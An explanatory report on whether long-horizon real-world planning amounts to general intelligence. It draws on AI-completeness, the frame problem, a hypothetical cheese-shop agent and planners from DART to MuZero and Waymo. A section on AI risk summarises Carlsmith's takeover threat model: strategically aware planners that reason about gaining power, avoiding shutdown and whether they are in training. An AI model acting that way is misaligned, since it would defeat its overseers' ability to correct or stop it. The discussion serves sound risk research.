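# Does long-horizon planning in the real world already amount to general intelligence?

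## What the question means and why it is asked

Researchers disagree about whether a machine that can carry out long plans in the real world must already be generally intelligent. Some think such plans require so much knowledge of objects, people and institutions that only a generally intelligent machine could carry them out. Others expect some machines to plan very well in one line of work and be useless outside it. Part of the disagreement is about what these terms mean, so this report defines them first.

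Renovating a kitchen is an example of long-horizon planning. The cabinets take eight weeks to arrive, so the owner has to order them before the old ones come out, and has to decide where the sink goes before ordering. The plumber also needs to know where the sink goes. The plasterer can't start until the electrician has finished, and the electrician doesn't reply for ten days. No single step is hard, but a wrong measurement in week one is discovered only in week ten, when the worktop doesn't fit, and the owner has to rearrange the remaining steps each time somebody is late.

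Planning means choosing actions now by working out where sequences of actions would lead, and revising the sequence as events unfold. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) similarly defines an agentic planner as a system that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans and then takes a trip from New York to San Francisco. A system counts as a planner, whatever goes on inside it, if an observer can predict its behavior by supposing that it models the consequences of its actions and picks the ones that serve its objectives. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, meets that standard, and so, as far as Carlsmith can tell, do various self-driving cars. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that only writes out a business plan on request, because the model is not using the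 plan to choose its own actions.

### What "long" means

A plan can be long because it takes a long time to finish, has many steps that depend on one another, or would take a person many hours of work. It can be long in one of these senses and short in another. Planting an oak and waiting forty years takes a long time but involves few steps and little work. Copying ten thousand addresses into a spreadsheet takes a person weeks, but a mistake in one line doesn't affect the next. A five-minute game of chess can include dozens of moves, each of which limits the moves after it.

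A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another, so early choices determine what is possible much later. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, bases its "time horizon" on human working time, which is easier to measure than this dependence. But working time is only a stand-in for dependence, and sometimes a poor one.

Dependence between steps also makes plans hard to compute. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a survey of AI methods for political scientists, reports a 1985 result by Chapman on plans that must achieve several goals at once. One action can defeat the goal of another, and checking for this in advance soon becomes intractable. The work of forming a plan grows exponentially with its length unless the planner can divide it into parts that don't interfere with each other. Mallery infers that people and organisations usually can't be planning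 from first principles and mostly reuse plans that worked before. This makes it harder to infer general intelligence from good plans. A builder working on a fortieth kitchen may largely be repeating what worked in the previous thirty-nine, and the finished kitchen doesn't show how well the builder would handle an unfamiliar job.

### Messy settings, world models and domains

A setting is messy when nobody has fully written down its rules, information is missing, other agents react to what the planner does, and feedback is late or hard to read. According to Mallery, expert systems, which were programs that stored a specialist's rules of thumb, worked in roughly the opposite conditions, where the relevant knowledge was complete, the boundaries were tight and little changed. When a task went beyond what the programmers had anticipated, the programs failed suddenly and could not recover, a defect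 researchers named brittleness.

The features of a mess can occur separately. Poker has complete written rules, but it also has hidden cards and opponents who react. A vegetable garden has no opponents, but the gardener waits months to find out whether the soil was wrong. When other agents are involved, the planner has to predict people who are also predicting the planner. Mallery judges that this makes planning considerably harder, and it applies to partners as well as rivals.

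A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict how its environment will respond to its actions. It could be an explicit simulation or something spread through the weights of a neural network. By this broad definition every planner has a world model, but some models cover more of the world than others. AlphaGo's covers only the Go board, as Carlsmith points out, whereas the kitchen owner's has to cover plaster, invoices and the fact that the electrician dislikes phone calls.

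A domain is a family of tasks that share objects, rules and measures of success, such as driving, chess or software engineering. Chess has clear boundaries, but software engineering doesn't, since a real project also involves customers who are unsure what they want, a budget, and perhaps a contract dispute. Mallery lists vague boundaries and dependence on other domains among the reasons specialists' knowledge was so hard to write down as rules.

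Here, general intelligence means roughly the ability to do well at most kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. Stricter formal definitions exist, but they conflict. Even the rough definition involves two abilities, learning tasks and performing them, which a system can have to different degrees. Carlsmith objects that the usual contrast between general and "narrow" AI conflates the two. A system might perform a thousand tasks well and still be slow to learn another.

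### "AI-complete"

People have suspected for decades that a system with one hard ability might have all the others too. Informally, a problem is AI-complete if only a generally intelligent system could solve it. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo is usually credited with coining the term in the 1980s. Erik Mueller applied it to daydreaming in a 1987 dissertation. A year later, Mallery used it in a footnote, writing that fully solving natural language would require fully solving artificial intelligence. In the same footnote, Mallery predicted a series of increasingly sophisticated partial solutions along the way.

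The term is modeled on "NP-complete", from the theory of how hard problems are for computers. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A reduction from A to B is a quick procedure that solves A by using a solver for B, so it shows that B is at least as hard as A, apart from the time the conversion takes. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other NP problem reduces to it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how NP-completeness connected thousands of problems from physics, biology and industry that had seemed unrelated.

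The hope behind "AI-complete" was that mental abilities are connected in the same way. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives two examples, building a system that can see as well as a human and building one that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. According to the entry, both problems look self-contained, but every attempt to solve them had foundered on the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. This explanation is the same in the 1991 and 2003 versions except for the year. Shapiro's 1992 encyclopedia article added knowledge representation and reasoning, as well as problem solving. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, a 2012 conference paper by Yampolskiy, collected more candidates, including machine translation, foreign policy and "commonsense planning". Shahaf and Amir had proposed the last of these in *Towards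 a theory of AI completeness* (2007).

The field has no accepted formal definition of AI-completeness. A 2003 attempt from computer security research counted a problem as hard if no existing program solved it and AI researchers agreed that a solution would be hard to find, which makes hardness partly a matter of opinion. Shahaf and Amir built a model of computation that includes a human and classified problems by how the effort divides between human and machine. Yampolskiy stays closest to the original analogy. His definition uses a "human oracle", a function that can compute whatever any human mind can. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and if a quick procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, is AI-complete by this definition because the examiner can pose any problem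 as a question and expect the solution as the answer. Chess is not, because a starting position on a standard board holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question.

The Turing test result follows easily because the rules of the test already let the examiner ask anything. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes a similar problem with defining completeness for P, which is roughly the set of problems a computer can solve quickly. A problem is complete for P if every other problem in P can be converted into it. If the conversion may use as much computing as P allows, every problem in P is complete and the label is uninformative, so the conversion has to be limited to less. The corresponding worry with planning is that a human does much of the intelligent work by breaking each job into pieces that a narrow planner can handle.

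The informal claims about vision and language came with no conversion procedure. According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, people usually use the term to convey how difficult a problem is. It has also been an unreliable guide to what machines would manage first. Large language models can now translate, and one can respond by calling them general, removing translation from the list of AI-complete problems, or, following Mallery's footnote, calling them a very good partial solution. The same choice will come up for planning.

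### How much planning the claim is about

The claim that planning in the real world amounts to general intelligence could refer to planning for one type of task, for a whole domain, or for any goal. A program that schedules kitchen installations from a list of parts, prices and delivery dates plans for one type of task. A system that runs renovations from the first phone call to the final invoice, and handles problems such as a burst pipe or a customer having second thoughts, plans for a domain. An open-ended planner does well at almost any goal a capable person could be set, such as fitting a kitchen one month and organising a field study of bats the next.

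The claim that long-horizon planning amounts to general intelligence is plainly false if the planning covers only one type of task, since a chess program can plan without being generally intelligent. If the planning covers any goal, the claim is close to true by definition. Learning Portuguese, proving a theorem and preparing a legal defence are all goals, so a system that can achieve nearly all goals does well across most kinds of cognitive task. Yampolskiy's encoding test gives the same two answers, because nobody can write a legal question as a chess position, but anyone can give it to an open-ended planner as a goal.

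The current dispute is about planning in particular domains, especially messy ones, where outside matters keep becoming relevant. People can easily argue past each other. One person shows that planning for any goal takes broad understanding, then credits that understanding to an agent that has spent a week managing one software project. Another notes that a chess program plans with little understanding and concludes that an agent could run the software project with equally little. Both switch from one kind of planning to another partway through the argument. Terms in the older literature can be stretched in a similar way. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Shapiro in which vision is AI-complete "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough", but most abilities would qualify if they were defined that broadly.

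The claim that planning requires general intelligence also differs from the stronger claim that general intelligence is nothing more than planning. If planning requires general intelligence, anything that plans well enough is general, but a general mind may also do much besides plan, such as recognise a face or get a joke. Shapiro's article came close to the stronger claim when it remarked that all of AI can be seen as problem solving and search, since every area of AI consists of problems to solve. A machine that ran a shipping firm superbly but understood nothing else would count against both claims, while a person of wide learning and quick understanding who cannot organise a week counts against only the stronger one.

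### Why AI risk researchers ask

Some arguments that AI could endanger humanity begin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Carlsmith's report, which assesses the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity, relies on three other properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Carlsmith states that this need not amount to AGI and could come from many smaller systems working together. A planner is strategically aware if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. For example, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if someone tried to switch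 it off. AlphaGo plans without this awareness, and Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars do too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets these criteria beside its own premises, which also include a specific kind of awareness, namely that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

The answer determines whether leaving AGI out of the argument makes it less demanding. If long-horizon planning in the real world already requires general intelligence, an argument that assumes machines can do it assumes at least as much as the original did, and a reader who doubts that AGI is possible has the same reason to doubt the new premise. If it doesn't, a system that nobody would call general could be dangerous. Such a system could be very good at understanding markets and persuasion, bad at almost everything else, and still understand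 its own position well enough to see the use of staying switched on. People who wait for AGI before they worry could then worry too late. The answer depends largely on how broad strategic awareness has to be. It requires a model of the world that covers shutdown, computing power and human reactions, which is far broader than a model of a Go board, but Carlsmith's definition leaves open how much narrower than a person's it could be.

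## The case that real-world planning requires general intelligence

In 1637 René Descartes argued that no machine could act sensibly in every situation life presents, and people who tie planning to general intelligence still reason in much this way. In part V of the *Discourse on Method*, he imagines machines that look and move like people and gives two ways to tell them from real people. The machines could not reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to them, and although they might do some things as well as a person or better, they would be sure to fail at others. Descartes explained the second failure by arguing that each part of a machine suits one particular action, so a machine would need a separate part for every kind of situation, and there are too many kinds for that to be practical. Reason, he wrote, is a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation.

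This argument is weaker against computers than against clockwork, because one computer can run any program. But a planner that may face too many situations to prepare for each one still needs some general way of dealing with them. The number of situations depends on the job, and a machine that only ever faced a thousand kinds could manage with a separate part for each.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence, thought a machine could have such a general ability, and illustrated it with a plan. "Programs with Common Sense" (1959) proposed a program, the advice taker, that would store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In McCarthy's example, someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program stores the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county,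 and that a person can walk around at home and drive around the county. It deduces that the first step is to walk to the car. McCarthy deliberately chose an easy problem because he thought programs lacked the ability to draw obvious conclusions from a large stock of ordinary knowledge.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked in *Discussion of the Paper*, which appeared with McCarthy's text. He objected that a taxi might be cheaper, that the traveller might do better to cancel the flight, and that the example left out time, although the right choice depends on when the plane leaves and how fast the car goes. He doubted that any program could take an arbitrary problem and separate the facts that matter to it from all the others in the universe. McCarthy replied that the example was never meant as a practical problem. He said it already contained the conceptual difficulties,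 and that once they were solved there, the rest would be easy to add. A quarter of a century later, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) that nobody had made planning by deduction work except in deliberately trivialised cases.

### A shop that has to make a profit

Suppose someone gives a system a phone line, an email address and £40,000, and tells it to open a small cheese shop and make a profit within a year. AI agents have run real shops, but an imaginary one can cover the whole job from the start.

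The system first needs premises. The landlord wants a five-year lease and mentions two other interested tenants, who may not exist. Bargaining well requires estimating what the landlord would really accept. It also requires knowing what a lease does: the rent stays due if the shop fails, a break clause would let the shop leave early, and the contract binds whoever signs it. The law doesn't treat software as a person, so a human or a company has to sign. The shop also needs permission to sell food, and two months into the lease an inspector may ask for a second sink that the unit has no room for.

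Then it has to buy stock, which spoils. Soft cheese keeps for a couple of weeks and hard cheese for months, and cut cheese dries out. If the shop buys cheese at £12 a kilo and sells all of it at £20, it earns £8 a kilo. If it throws a fifth away, it takes in £16 for each kilo it bought and earns only £4. It then has to buy 400 kilos a month instead of 200 to cover a rent of £1,600, so misjudging how fast brie ripens in July could be enough to close the shop.

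After the shop opens, most of the trouble comes from people. A café offers to order every week in return for a discount now, and the system has to judge whether the orders will ever come. A supplier makes a third late delivery and again blames a broken-down van. A customer returns half a cheese and says it was off. Some of these people are honest, and a system that treated them all as liars would soon lose its customers and suppliers.

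The system also has to plan for its own future behavior and limitations. Agreeing in April to buy 60 kilos of Stilton in December is sensible only if it will still have a record of the agreement and won't have spent the money on something else. If it tends to make mistakes in long calculations, it should arrange for someone to check them. If its makers replace the underlying model in September, the new version will be responsible for existing agreements and will need notes good enough to carry them out.

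In practice, a single problem can require several of these kinds of knowledge. The shop deducts tax from its assistant's wages and holds the money until it is due, so its bank balance in November includes money it owes. A system that spends the balance on Christmas stock has misunderstood a tax rule, but whether the shop recovers the money depends on how many people buy the cheese before it spoils.

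### Breadth

Planning for the shop therefore requires models of physical things, people, institutions and the planner itself. People who think planning requires general intelligence point out that all four are open-ended. The supplier's excuse might involve a van, a strike, a flood or a divorce, and the system must know roughly how such things go to judge it. A system with all four models would understand a good part of what an educated adult understands.

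A machine that plans in the real world might still have only a shallow understanding of most subjects. A shopkeeper can judge an excuse about a flooded road without knowing any hydrology, and plenty of people run good shops while knowing little about most things. Their example shows that the work draws on a small part of each subject, and mostly the same part from week to week. It doesn't prove that a machine could do the work without general intelligence, because these people are generally intelligent.

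The breadth of real-world planning therefore suggests that a planner must know a little about a great many things. That falls short of general intelligence, since a system can know a little about strikes without being able to settle one. The shop example alone can't show how detailed a planner's model has to be, though some theorems bear on that question.

### Relevance

A second argument, about how the planner uses what it knows, is that any fact may be relevant to any step. A cheese shop's sales on a Saturday in May may depend on a cup final that keeps half the town at home, but nobody setting up the shop would think to list football among the things the planner needs to follow.

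Researchers first encountered the difficulty in a narrow form, the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that plans in formal logic needs sentences stating both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a program knows that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If it paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, it can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because its premises don't rule out that moving things changes their colour. With *M* actions and *N* properties, the programmer has to add almost *M* × *N* sentences about what doesn't change, or nearly 200,000 for a shop with 200 actions and 1,000 properties.

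Logicians have more or less solved this version with a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion, so they developed logics in which a new premise can.

Dennett used the same name for a wider problem, which he illustrated with three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when R1 pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but didn't infer that moving the wagon would move the bomb. The second, R1D1, does infer the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is working out irrelevant ones, such as how many times the wheels will turn. The third, R2D1, is taught to tell relevant conclusions from irrelevant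 ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing the thousands it has decided to ignore. A useful planner has to ignore nearly everything it knows without first inspecting each item.

Even tiny plans need a lot of knowledge. Dennett's plan for a midnight snack of a turkey sandwich and a beer relies on the facts that friction will hold the turkey between the slices while the plate moves and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't be spreading mayonnaise. Programmers noticed such facts, which people use without noticing, because a computer starts out knowing nothing.

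The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), drew a conclusion about how a mind that plans must be organised. Fodor's modules are specialised mental systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of modules from the book, including speed, restriction to one domain, and "informational encapsulation", which means that the system can draw only on its own store of information. Vision is partly encapsulated, since someone who knows that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still sees one as longer.

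Fodor argued that deciding what to believe can't work this way, because anything a person knows might be relevant, just as evidence for a scientific theory can come from anywhere. A stock-control module with no access to football news orders too much for the cup final. Its designers can add football news, but it still lacks the weather forecast, or the rumour that the bakery next door is about to close. However they divide up the knowledge, some decision will need facts from two modules that can't share them. So the part of the mind that makes such decisions needs access to information from every source. Fodor's purest example was reasoning by analogy, which uses knowledge of one subject to think about another that had seemed unrelated.

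Fodor saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining such thinking as computation at all. His view is therefore hard to use in arguing that a machine that plans well must be generally intelligent. If he was right, no program could plan well in a messy setting, whether or not it was good at anything else.

Several replies try to make the problem more manageable. One is that people overlook things too, so a machine needs only a good enough cut-off. Fodor answered that somebody still has to say where the cut-off goes, which was the original problem. Peter Carruthers's *On Fodor's Problem* (2003) objects to the comparison with science, because science is public, relies on books and records, and changes over months or centuries, whereas a person's thinking is private and takes seconds or minutes. The objection is fair for a short task such as making a sandwich. It applies much less to a year's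 work in a shop, which also relies on records and other people and lasts for months, so on the features Carruthers lists, long-horizon planning is more like science than like a passing thought.

Fodor and Dennett were writing about machines that store knowledge as explicit sentences. A neural network doesn't go through a list of sentences deciding which to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think the frame problem arises for networks anyway, but the problem no longer looks like a proof that machines can't work out what to ignore.

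In a messy setting such as a shop, unlike in chess, the facts that might matter aren't fixed in advance, so any planner still needs wide access to information and a sense of what to use. Access is the easy part. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but it can't determine when a problem calls for them. Even a planner that meets both requirements could be bad at most tasks. For example, it could recognize that a lawsuit threatens the shop but lack the skill to win it.

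### Length

Long ventures run into surprises that short ones usually escape. Suppose each day has a 1 in 100 chance of bringing something the planner didn't foresee, independently of the other days. The chance of going 300 days without a surprise is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a 300-day venture has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one. For a 30-day venture the chance is only 26%. A planner that could only follow a prepared plan would finish about three in four 30-day ventures and about one in twenty 300-day ventures.

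Long ventures run into problems that the planner didn't foresee and so couldn't specifically prepare for. A planner that reliably finishes them must be able to deal with unfamiliar situations, which is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

Dennett described what happens to systems without this ability. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank had proposed giving machines a stock of stereotyped situations, such as a visit to a restaurant, so that a machine could predict what would normally happen and ignore what was irrelevant. Such systems behave sensibly while events stay close to the stereotype, but beyond that they are as brittle as expert systems. Dennett compared them to insects that keep repeating a fixed routine after it has stopped making sense. The designer can add a provision for the case that went wrong, but the system will still fail in other cases the designer didn't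 foresee.

However, many unforeseen events aren't very strange. The system may not foresee that the fridge will fail on the 140th day, but it can easily have a procedure for broken fridges. Suppose a surprise comes on one day in 100, and the system can handle nine surprises in ten. Then it meets a surprise it can't handle on one day in 1,000, and its chance of meeting at least one in 300 days is 26%. If it can handle 99 in 100, the chance is 3%. So the result depends almost entirely on the share of surprises the system can't handle, and we can't infer that share from the length of the venture.

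The assumption that days are independent also matters, because bad days often come together. A burst pipe, for example, can ruin a delivery the next day and lead to an argument with the insurer the day after. If bad days always came in runs of three, with the same number overall, the chance of at least one bad day in 300 would be about 63% instead of 95%.

A planner can also handle some surprises without being clever. A shop with three months' rent in the bank can survive many mistakes, and sometimes the best response is to wait. Dennett suspected that intelligent people avoid painting themselves into corners less by planning well than by remembering stories about people who did and checking their progress often. Recalling the right story at the right time still takes some understanding, but much of the recovery comes from checking progress and having spare money and time, and a fairly narrow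 planner could do both.

### Embedding

Almost any cognitive task can be a step in some plan. Running the cheese shop may involve reading a letter in Italian. Discussing a catering contract with a hotel manager may require playing chess with him. If somebody offers a prize for proving a theorem, proving it is one way to pay the rent. For any task, we can choose a goal that depends on it, so a planner that is good at achieving every goal must be good at every task.

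This argument is sound for open-ended planners, but for them the claim was already close to true by definition. It is easy to misapply to the shop, because the fact that every task is part of some plan doesn't mean that any one plan includes every task. One year in one shop might involve a few dozen kinds of task, and the planner can avoid many of those. It can decline the chess game and look for another hotel, and it needs even fewer skills if it delegates what it can't do itself.

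The argument is more useful if the system must succeed reliably. Suppose it opens a thousand shops in different towns and nearly all of them make a profit, though nobody could have known beforehand which tasks each shop would involve. The system must then be good at, or able to get around, every kind of task that comes up in more than a small share of the shops, including arithmetic, bargaining, reading contracts and calming a shop assistant who wants to quit. This is a wide range of tasks, but it is limited to those that arise in running shops.

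In 1994, Tom Bylander proved a mathematical result related to this argument, about what computer scientists call classical planning. A classical planning problem consists of a list of facts that can each be true or false, a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before the planner can take it and effects that follow. The problem is to determine whether any sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. Bylander proved that this is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The class includes all of NP. As with NP-completeness, every problem in the class can be efficiently converted into a planning problem.

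The reduction describes a computer as a planning problem. The facts record what is in each memory cell and which instruction comes next, each action carries out one step of the computation, and the goal is for the computer to stop with the answer "yes". A plan exists exactly when the computer would give that answer. Such plans can be very long. With only 20 facts, there are more than a million possible states, and in the worst case the shortest plan passes through all of them.

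So planning does contain a huge range of other problems, as defenders of the embedding argument say. But Bylander's result applies only when someone has already supplied a model that lists every fact and states every action's effects exactly. In the cheese shop, working out those facts and effects is most of the job. A program could also answer every classical planning problem correctly without understanding any of them, by trying one sequence of actions after another and keeping count so that it knew when to give up, although this might take longer than the age of the universe.

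### Why training might give a planner more than its job needs

All this leaves room for a planner that understands only as much as its job needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous by default, doubts that developers would get such a planner by methods like today's. He argued about it with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher, in a long written dialogue in September 2021. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated.

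Yudkowsky compared the problem to training a system to drive red cars. The system could also drive a blue car, even if it had never been trained on a blue one, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. He thought that abilities that look very different, such as chipping stone handaxes and proving theorems, also share more than people realise. Asked why training should find the shared ability, he replied that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that one set of overlapping methods for solving them all is easier to find than a separate solution for each. In the cheese shop example, the landlord's bluff, the café's promise and the supplier's van are three such subproblems, and a decent general understanding of people would help with all of them.

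Yudkowsky's main example from nature was human evolution. Our ancestors evolved under pressure to make tools and, later, to outwit one another, but never to build nuclear power plants. He suggested that people could then use their ability to model others to model themselves, which made human intelligence more general, and that the abilities that grew out of all this happened to be enough for nuclear engineering.

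Ngo replied that understanding the world and acting in it come in degrees. Analysing data from a particle collider takes much less of both than being a chief executive. He imagined an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason very well over those periods and still lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky answered that which underlying abilities a task needed mattered more than how much of them it needed. Ngo agreed, but thought a system could have a little of the ability to reason about causing effects in the world, depending on its training data.

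The imagined scientist, a broad reasoner who can't manage a long project, shows how general ability might exist without long-horizon planning. Refuting the claim that long-horizon planning requires general ability would instead take a system that can manage a year-long project but is bad at almost everything outside it. Ngo's picture of separate, trainable skills makes such a system easier to imagine, since long memory would be just one more skill, but he didn't describe one.

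Yudkowsky's claim was about what training is likely to produce first, not about what planning strictly requires. When Ngo paraphrased him as claiming that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks would need to search in a very general way, Yudkowsky replied, "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He said one could in principle build an AI that could drive red cars but not blue ones. Asked whether an AI could design nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised skills and no general ability to learn, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default".

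That makes his version a prediction about training, so evidence about trained systems can support or undermine it. The two couldn't settle it by argument. Yudkowsky said he had never had much luck explaining what the shared structure was. He argued instead that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will tend to think them more separate than they are. Ngo pointed out that ignorance also makes people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much quicker to assume that any sentient creature could both see and hear.

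Later that month, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo started from the observation that AI systems had met several "grand challenges", including chess, while being much less general than people had thought necessary. This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction. The chess case is evidence that people overestimate how much generality a task needs, but it is weaker evidence about shops, because the rules of chess are complete and fit on a page.

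The dialogue also covers what counts as planning. Ngo had suggested a system that only writes plans down for people to read. Soares said some readers would see a difference between describing a plan that would work and carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but thought it small, because a single command could connect the plans to the world. On this view, working out the plan is the part that requires understanding. That fits the breadth and relevance arguments well, but it fits the length argument less well, because the first surprise would make a written plan for the shop out of date, and the system would have to notice and write another.

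### Claims about the agents of 2026

Some people now argue in the other direction, from the long tasks that AI agents already do to the conclusion that AGI has arrived. Sequoia's *2026*, an essay by partners at the venture capital firm published in January 2026, calls long-horizon agents "functionally AGI". The partners write that, as investors, they have no standing to propose a technical definition, and they offer a functional one instead, in which AGI is the ability to figure things out. They say this takes background knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and the ability to keep trying until something works, and that long-horizon agents supplied the last of these.

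Their example is a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to lead the firm's work with outside developers. The agent starts with job titles, finds them uninformative, and switches to conference talks. It checks which speakers have a lively following online, then looks for those who have recently been posting less, since that can mean they have lost interest in their jobs. This leaves three people. One has just taken a new post and another runs a company that has just raised money, so the agent drafts an email to the third, 31 minutes after it started.

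The step about people posting less is a good example of relevance, because few programmers would have thought to put it in a recruiting program. But the task is short, and little in it is irreversible. If the candidate isn't interested, the founder has lost half an hour, whereas a bad lease lasts five years. Sequoia estimated that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes and conceded that they still lose track and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. The partners name four general models that one can already "hire" and then list others that are on the way, most of them separate products for professions such as law, recruiting, computer security testing, and chip design. One would expect such a list if planners were good within their own domains.

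The February 2026 post *AGI is Here* applies four tests: thinking, planning, achieving goals, and being flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. Its author, a programmer who used the newest models every day, judged that they clearly passed the first three and called them "minimum viable AGI". The author treated flexibility as a separate test rather than inferring it from planning, and thought it was the only one open to real debate.

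Readers who disagreed did so partly over planning. One thought long-range planning was still a major gap, since the models could do only about 12 hours' worth of human work before needing help, and linked this to their inability to keep learning. Another said the models were much less competent outside coding. A third had watched an earlier model, Opus 4, plan and monitor its own work well while writing code, but get confused on tasks only slightly outside that area. This reader concluded that the model's skill at managing its own thinking was specialised to a very narrow domain.

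## The case that strong planning can stay within one domain

Long before the agents of 2026, some machines planned well in one kind of work and could do nothing else. People who think strong planning can stay within one domain begin their argument with these machines. They can accept that running a cheese shop takes some knowledge of leases, cheese and suppliers. But they deny that a planner must keep adding such knowledge until it is generally intelligent, because each job needs a limited amount, and engineers can often redesign a job so that it needs less.

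### Four planners, 1991 to 2019

In 1991, around the time of the Gulf War, the US military began using DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to schedule the transport of people and supplies. One plan could involve up to 50,000 vehicles, loads and people over weeks or months. The steps depended closely on one another, since a ship can't unload at an occupied berth. Human planners supplied the world model as databases of ports, ships, aircraft and cargo, and DART produced in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. By 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI in 30 years.

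DART could represent only transport. If an ally was about to close a port for political reasons, a person had to know that and update the port's entry. Carlsmith's definition of a planner also requires a system to use its plans to choose its own actions. DART is a weak example of this because people carried out its plans.

NASA's Remote Agent did act on its own plans, controlling the Deep Space 1 probe for a few days in May 1999, tens of millions of miles from Earth. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a fixed sequence of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine. One program turned these goals into plans, the main one covering about two days. A second program carried out the plans, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to detect faults. Engineers had written the model by hand, describing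 what the valves, switches and thrusters did when they worked or failed. When NASA simulated a camera that wouldn't switch off and a thruster stuck shut, Remote Agent found ways around both.

Remote Agent then failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. Two parts of its software were each waiting for the other because of a timing error that had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of chances. Remote Agent could not diagnose the fault because its model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not its own code. People on Earth found the cause, and Remote Agent achieved its remaining goals in a shorter run later that week.

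Unlike a space probe, OpenAI Five faced opponents. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map and each team can see only part of it. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public over four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a Dota game lasts about 45 minutes and took the system around 20,000 moves, compared with roughly 80 for chess and 150 for Go.

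OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself and had no separate component for searching ahead. Whatever world model it had was spread through its neural network. It counts as a planner because its play makes sense if one assumes it was weighing consequences. The engineers scripted some decisions, including the order in which characters bought equipment. The system could play 17 of the game's 117 characters. When the game's makers changed the rules, the engineers had to adapt the system and train it further.

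MuZero, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, searched ahead using a model it had learned. Schrittwieser and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it without giving it the rules for how the pieces move. A neural network turned the board or screen into an internal state, which didn't have to resemble a board as long as it led to good choices. For each action considered, the network predicted the next internal state, any reward, the most promising moves from there and how well the game would eventually turn out. A search procedure used these predictions to compare sequences of actions. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) later found that the predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went, though the search made up for many of the errors.

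MuZero played Go, chess and shogi better than any human. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one trained on Go could not play chess. DeepMind later applied the same method to video compression, where MuZero sets how much data to use for each frame. The method was therefore fairly general, but each planner it produced worked in only one domain.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is a much harder test because anyone can walk into the road. Researchers and engineers often called it AI-complete, arguing that a driver has to guess what children, cyclists and drunk people will do next and make sense of things nobody has seen on a road before. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had repeatedly promised self-driving cars, wrote in 2021 that general self-driving required solving a large part of real-world AI.

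Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has since built a large driverless taxi service. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). It had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

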